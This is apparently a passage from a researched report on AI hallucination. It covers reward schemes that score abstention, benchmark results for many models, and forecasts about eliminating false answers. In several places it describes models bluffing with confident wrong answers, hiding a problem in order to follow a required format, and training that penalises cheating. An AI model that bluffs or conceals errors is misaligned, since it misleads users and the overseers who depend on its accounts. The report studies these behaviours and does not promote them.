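| Further training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, declining scored as an error | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
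| Reinforcement learning, declining scored 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the untrained model, the three-way reward raised accuracy by 7 points and removed about two thirds of the wrong answers. But training for accuracy alone raised accuracy by 8 points more than the three-way reward did, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would still choose accuracy-only training.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for declining. If declining earns a, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering pays when p is above (1 + a)/2. On CRAG, the set of questions they used for training, the results with documents were:

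| Score for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only about one point of right ones. Raising it again to 75% removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6 points of right ones. The first errors can be removed with little loss of right answers because the model assigns them low confidence. After that, a developer has to give up more and more right answers for each error avoided.

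The new behaviour carried over to other tasks. Wei and colleagues trained their models only on CRAG, but the three-way reward also reduced Llama's wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 16.3% to 12.7% and raised its right answers from 83.0% to 84.6%. But a model trained with fixed "I don't know" labels declined 91% of the mathematics problems and solved 2%, although the original model could solve most of them.

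Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ilya Sutskever had hoped would solve the problem, produced mixed results in the same experiments. When Llama had no documents to consult, the training reduced its wrong answers on CRAG from 44.5% to 35.3%. On the other three sets of factual questions, wrong answers increased, in one case from 49.2% to 60.8%. The experiments tested only one implementation on a small model, and the large companies' versions may work better.

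### Is changing the reward still patching?

Penalizing errors covers more than patching one known kind of hallucination, because the penalty applies to every question the developer grades, including questions that produce kinds of error nobody has identified yet.

A model that has learned from fixed examples to decline to answer can lose the habit if later training rewards guessing. Later training that penalises errors reinforces the habit.

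But a developer has to change more than one reward. A coding task may reward a program that passes its tests, and a writing task may reward text that people like. Each reward can encourage bluffing in a different way, and penalizing bluffing in one task may do little to reduce it in the others. GPT-5.2's answers to questions about missing images show that the goal of following a required format can keep a model from admitting that something is wrong. The developer therefore still has to fix training tasks one at a time, though there are probably far fewer of them than there are hallucinations.

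The penalty also depends on a grader that can recognise errors, because any false claim the grader misses still earns the model a reward. Recognising errors is easy for a birthday and hard for a long report. When OpenAI used a model with web access to check factual claims in ChatGPT's replies, it agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did, so the grader's true accuracy may be higher.

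Even with a perfect grader, a model that assigns 100% confidence to a wrong answer has no incentive to abstain, because its confidence exceeds every target below 100%.

### Have developers adopted such scoring?

OpenAI has argued publicly for penalising confident errors, and it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete impossible tasks. Its SimpleQA results suggest that the change affected small models much more than large ones:

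| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |

Larger models know more, so they have less reason to decline, but that can't fully explain the difference. If a model answered only when it was at least 75% sure, and its confidence was accurate, at least 75% of its answers would be right. When gpt-5-thinking answered, it was right 58% of the time. Either it was trained to answer at a lower level of confidence, or it was overconfident.

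Kalai and colleagues suggest one reason why it may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while one with a little ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

OpenAI reports that its work on aligning GPT-6 Astra extended to "our grading during reinforcement learning", and that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Neither statement shows whether the training penalises a wrong birthday more than "I don't know". Some of Wei's co-authors at Meta have developed a reward that does distinguish between the two, but a research paper is not evidence that a company uses the method in its products.

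Some benchmarks, including the factual knowledge test AA-Omniscience, now count wrong answers separately from abstentions. Kalai and colleagues think adding such tests will not be enough while the main leaderboards still reward lucky guesses. They want the existing benchmarks to state a confidence target in each question's instructions. A model could then guess only when guessing is harmless, and developers would no longer have to choose one level of caution for every use.

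## How far have measured hallucination rates fallen?

On a benchmark of hard factual questions in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it didn't get right, and declined or half-answered the rest. A year later, the lowest rate on that benchmark was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The two models differ mainly in how often they decline to answer, so the lower rate doesn't show that hallucinations are nearly eliminated. On a test that asks for longer answers with sources, about three claims in ten were still unsupported in 2026, even when the model could search the web.

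### What AA-Omniscience measures

Both percentages come from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document. For example, it dropped one that asked when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The company also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough.

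The model has no search tool and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model is uncertain counts as not attempted.

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The two main measures are

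net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

AA hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score deducts as much for an error as it awards for a right answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

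The AA hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. A model that answered every question and got 99% of them right would have a rate of 100%, because it answered the other 1% wrongly instead of declining. The rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so it can move in the opposite direction from the error rate, which measures how often a user gets a false answer.

### The fall from 88% to 4%

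The table shows results for some leading models over the year. Artificial Analysis does not prominently report all of these figures, so some are calculated from the formulas above: all figures for wrong and declined answers, the hallucination rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and the figure for Gemini 4 Carbon's right answers. Rounding can shift the calculated rates by a few points and the other calculated figures by about a point.

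| Model | Listed | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | AA hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Nov 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

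The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's share of correct answers was 14 points higher than the previous leader's, but its hallucination rate was the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google had added knowledge to the model without making it more likely to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly.

By April 2026 its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a net score of 33. It was not among the three most accurate entries, so it got at most 56% of the questions right. That means it got at most about 23% wrong, and its hallucination rate was at most slightly over half. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which got the most questions right that month, still guessed on nearly all the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

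xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate in April, at 17%. The earlier Grok 4 had a rate of 64% and got 39% of the questions right, so it got about 39% wrong. Grok 4.20 was not in the top three by net score, so its net score was at most 20. Given its 17% rate, it therefore got at most about 32% of the questions right and between 12% and 17% wrong. xAI cut wrong answers by more than half, but the share of right answers also fell by at least seven points.

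Gemini 4 Argon seems to show a similar tradeoff. Its hallucination rate of 4% is the lowest on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as listed on 1 November 2026, but its net score is outside the top three and is therefore at most 46. This means Argon answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly, at least ten points below Carbon. It answers only 2–4% of the questions wrongly, and declines or partially answers at least about half.

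Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Argon also exaggerates the fall, because low rates already existed in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports a rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model. Among the models Artificial Analysis highlighted, the lowest rate fell from 26% to 4% in a year. Haiku got only 16% of all the questions right and, by the formula, about 22% wrong.

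In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with an even lower hallucination rate of 1%, but this measure can mean little by itself. The model, which is tiny by current standards at about a billion weights, achieved that rate by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer.

Among Anthropic's larger models, the hallucination rate rose from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to about 69% for Fable 5.1. Fable still gets fewer questions wrong, 22% against 31%, because it knows so much more. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and gets at most 66% of the questions right, so it gets at most about 18% wrong. A user who wants fewer false statements would prefer either newer model to Claude 4.1 Opus, although Fable looks worse on hallucination rate alone.

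The error rate of OpenAI's models has fallen too. GPT-5.5 got 37% wrong in April. GPT-6 Astra, which led in September with a net score of 44, got at most 65% right, which implies it got at most about 21% wrong.

### Are the figures comparable?

During the year, Artificial Analysis twice replaced the model that grades its test, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It moved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash and then, in August or September 2026, to GPT-5.6 Luna. The first change may explain why Gemini 3 Pro's measured accuracy rose from 53% in November 2025 to 56% in April 2026. If so, a new grader can move a score by about three points, too little to explain a fall in wrong answers from 41% to 5%.

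Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and warns that most models score lower as a result even though they haven't got worse. Removing questions that a model always gets right should lower its accuracy and net score but not change its hallucination rate, because that rate excludes correct answers.

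Fable 5.1 was among the leaders on both versions, so its results can be compared directly. Its accuracy went from 67% to 68% and its net score from 43 to 46. Its implied hallucination rate went from about 73% to about 69%, a difference that rounding could produce. The new version is therefore no harder than the old one for this model. The change of questions probably explains little of the gap between Carbon and the models of 2025, though rescoring Gemini 3 Pro on the new version would be a better test.

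Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original 6,000 questions, so developers could also have trained their models on those, but there is good evidence against memorisation. Across 86 models, net scores on the public questions are on average only 0.2 points lower than on the private ones, and the correlation between the two is 0.991. Developers could still have trained models on similar questions with a similar instruction to decline when unsure, which would improve both sets of scores.

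The rates are a limited guide to ordinary use because the instruction invites the model to say "I don't know." Kim and colleagues found that this invitation greatly changes how a model handles questions it would get wrong, and few people begin a conversation that way. The grading also has no category for a suitably hedged error, so a model that answered "perhaps 28.0, but I'm not certain" could get the same mark as one that stated 28.0 without hedging.

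### How many right answers does a low error rate cost?

In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model had to withhold half its right answers to bring its errors down to 5%. Gemini 4 Carbon has reached about that error rate in actual testing, with about 5% of the questions wrong and 59% right. When it gives a full answer, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 57% for Gemini 3 Pro.

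Fable gives nine percentage points more right answers than Carbon but over four times as many wrong ones. If Carbon were able to give exactly the right answers that Fable gives, its caution would prevent about 14% of them, a modest loss. But a comparison between two companies' models can't establish the size of the loss, because Carbon might be able to answer many more questions correctly than Fable, or fewer.

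We don't have Carbon's accuracy when it has to answer every question, so the table calculates how much accuracy it loses by declining for several possible values, ignoring partial answers. The table also gives the AUROC, treating an answer as high confidence and declining as low confidence.

| Carbon's accuracy if it always answered | Right answers it withholds | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 0.93 |
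| 70% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 27% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.60 |

If Carbon would get close to 60% of the questions right when made to answer them all, it separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than almost any published method. If it would get 80% right, that ability is ordinary, and its low error rate comes from being able to answer most questions correctly and declining many of them anyway. The true figure is probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom, since even Fable would reach at most 78% if it answered every declined question correctly, but nobody outside Google can be sure.

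Even if Carbon would have been right on every question it declined, it would be withholding only about 39% of its right answers, compared with more than half in the simulation's weaker case. So an error rate of 5% doesn't require a loss as large as the simulation's, at least on short factual questions. This result doesn't contradict Yona and colleagues' conjecture that perfect separation is impossible, because Carbon still makes errors and presumably still declines some questions it could have answered.

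Artificial Analysis could settle most of this by giving Carbon the same 3,000 questions once more, with an instruction to always answer, and comparing the two sets of results question by question.

### Longer answers with sources

Short questions leave out much of what people use models for. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations where they must support their claims with citations. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. One is whether a witness may testify about the travel plans of a mechanic on trial for assault. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

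For the first three subjects, a program picks five claims from each reply and looks up the source the model cited for each, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, where citations are rare, the whole reply fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%. Without search, the same model's rate was 60.0%. The rate for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode fell from 53.8% to 38.2% with search.

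Without search, a model has to recall its sources from memory, and a true statement with an invented citation counts as an error. These percentages therefore don't measure the share of statements that are false. The program that judges the claims also makes mistakes. When Fan and colleagues compared it with two human annotators on about 120 claims, it agreed with them on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported the content, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. An error rate measured at 30% could therefore be several points too high or too low.

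Newer and larger models hallucinated less. GPT-5's rate without reasoning was 71.8% and GPT-5.2's was 58.8%, while the smallest model in the GPT-5 family reached 85.1%. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate, but more reasoning did not always lower it further. On legal questions, its rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed close to 45% at every setting. Models that reason for longer tend to write more detailed answers with more references, which creates more opportunities for error.

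Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first reply appeared again in later replies. Hallucination rates tended to rise over the conversation in subjects that needed citations, but fell in programming. Fan and colleagues think they fell because programming conversations usually narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function, which leaves less to invent.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, the models were more likely to decline to answer when a painting or paper was made up than when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training text just enough to encourage a guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy, whose name it recognised, fits this explanation. The result means that a fix for invented terms, like the one that worked on Gemma, addresses the easier of the two cases.

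### What web search fixes

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report separate rates for two kinds of citation failure, false references and unsupported content. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, a relative drop of 82%. Its rate of unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, a relative drop of 65%.

The second rate includes claims whose source doesn't exist, since a nonexistent paper can't support anything. Subtracting the false references from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't contain:

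| Research questions | False reference | Real reference, unsupported content | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed most of the invented papers from both models' answers. It also halved Claude's misuse of real papers but barely reduced GPT-5.2's. A model can confirm that a paper exists from its title, which appears in many places online, but it must read the paper to check its findings. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably explains why search reduced misuse so much more for Claude.

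A model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader could easily miss this error, and a program that checks only whether references exist would not catch it.

Search did not help everywhere. With search, Claude's hallucination rate on programming tasks rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Differences this small could be chance, but neither result shows the large gains seen on research papers and medical guidelines.

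On short questions with well-documented answers, search comes much closer to solving the problem. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 thinking on SimpleQA with web search. The model got 55% right without search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room left for improvement. Practical elimination may be near for someone who only asks questions of this type and lets the model search.

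Search also narrows the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports results for Google's FACTS benchmark. On closed-book questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. On tasks that allowed searching, they scored 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. The two sets contain different questions, so the gains don't isolate the effect of search. The scores also measure accuracy, which treats a wrong guess the same as declining to answer.

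A model still needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", short for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and accurately describe the wrong subject.

### A measure that did not fall

Some hallucinations involve information already in the model's input, and neither stored knowledge nor search would prevent them. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on small artificial worlds, some laid out on grids, where researchers know exactly what is true. On the hardest grid tests, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had an average hallucination rate of 15.5%. GPT-5.5, released a year later, averaged 17.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 17.8%.

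This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it appears. The hard set consists of the 12 combinations of task and text format on which at least five models had rates of 20% or more. Selecting tests that current models fail hides progress on tests they now pass. The 1.6-point gap between o3 and GPT-5.5 is also small compared with their differences on individual tests, which go in both directions. o3 and GPT-5.5 had rates of 18.8% and 36.3% on one test, and 26.2% and 17.5% on another. Even so, there was no visible gain on these tests in a year when error rates on factual questions fell steeply.

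### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI reports error rates of roughly 1% for its GPT-5 series of thinking models, much lower than the rates on independent benchmarks. OpenAI's rates are for typical ChatGPT conversations, many about well-documented subjects, while AA-Omniscience selects questions that are hard for models. The two results don't conflict, because a model could make errors in 1% of ordinary conversations and on 20% of expert questions.

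The measurements differ in how far outsiders can check them. OpenAI chooses the conversations and runs the program that grades them, and nobody else can repeat the test. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations where users had flagged a mistake is a sensible way to check whether a new model repeats known errors. It is less informative about errors that users never noticed, and a relative improvement doesn't show how often either model is wrong.

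OpenAI's figures also reflect several possible causes. When a ChatGPT model can search, a lower error rate may come from better searching, more stored knowledge or greater caution. Readers could see which had changed if developers reported right, wrong and declined answers separately, with search on and off.

### What people predicted

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder then running the start-up Inflection AI, expected hallucination to be largely eliminated by 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought that same year that the problem would be much reduced in a year and a half or two years, and that people would then stop talking about it.

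Judging by hard questions, Suleyman's forecast failed. In November 2025, 33 of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini 3 Pro, released days later, got about 41% of the questions wrong. In *HalluHard*, published in February 2026, no system had a hallucination rate below 30%. The forecast holds up better if it was about simple questions answered with search, where the best systems had reached about 95% accuracy.

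Altman's forecast was partly right. By mid-2025, models made far fewer errors on ordinary questions than the ChatGPT of 2023, which invented court cases for a lawyer's brief. But people were still talking about hallucination, and OpenAI itself published a long paper on its causes in September 2025.

In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that the hallucination problem was already gone. No measurement supports this claim taken literally. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best net score on AA-Omniscience, still got about one in 14 of its attempted answers wrong, and Fable 5.1 got about one in four wrong. The claim is less far-fetched for a search-assisted assistant answering everyday questions, but even OpenAI's self-reported error rate of around 1% would produce a great many false statements given how much people use ChatGPT.

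### What falling rates reveal about patching

A model can give fewer wrong answers by knowing more or by declining more often, and the AA-Omniscience figures show both. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, wrong answers fell by about 36 points but right answers rose by only about five, so Carbon seems to decline most of the questions that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, wrong answers fell by about nine points, while right answers rose by 32 and declined questions fell by 23. Anthropic's improvement came from added knowledge, and its newer model is more inclined to guess when it doesn't know.

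Google's results are what we would expect from a successful patch to the habit of guessing, but several different changes could have produced them, and developers rarely disclose what they changed. Google could have trained Carbon on written refusals, as Meta did with Llama 3. It could also have penalised wrong answers during reinforcement learning, as Wei and colleagues did, or found a better internal signal of uncertainty. The method matters for patching because penalising every error is a much broader change than training on a set of examples.

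Developers also have a new reason to make models decline to answer. Since January 2026, AA-Omniscience has counted towards the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of overall ability. The current version of the index gives 10 of its 100 points to accuracy on the test and 5 to avoiding hallucination. A model that declines every question would earn 5 of those 15 points, and so would one that answers every question and gets half of them right. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted, which was a main leaderboard that no longer treats "I don't know" as an error. The fall in rates during 2026 is consistent with their argument that scoring encourages guessing, but the timing is weak evidence because several developers' rates had begun to differ widely before the index changed.

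We could learn more about patching from falling rates if the same models took several kinds of test. If Google trained Carbon only to stop guessing at short factual questions, it should do well on AA-Omniscience but no better than its predecessors at representing a cited paper accurately or noticing that an image is missing. If Google trained it more generally to check whether it has the information it needs, it should have improved at all three.
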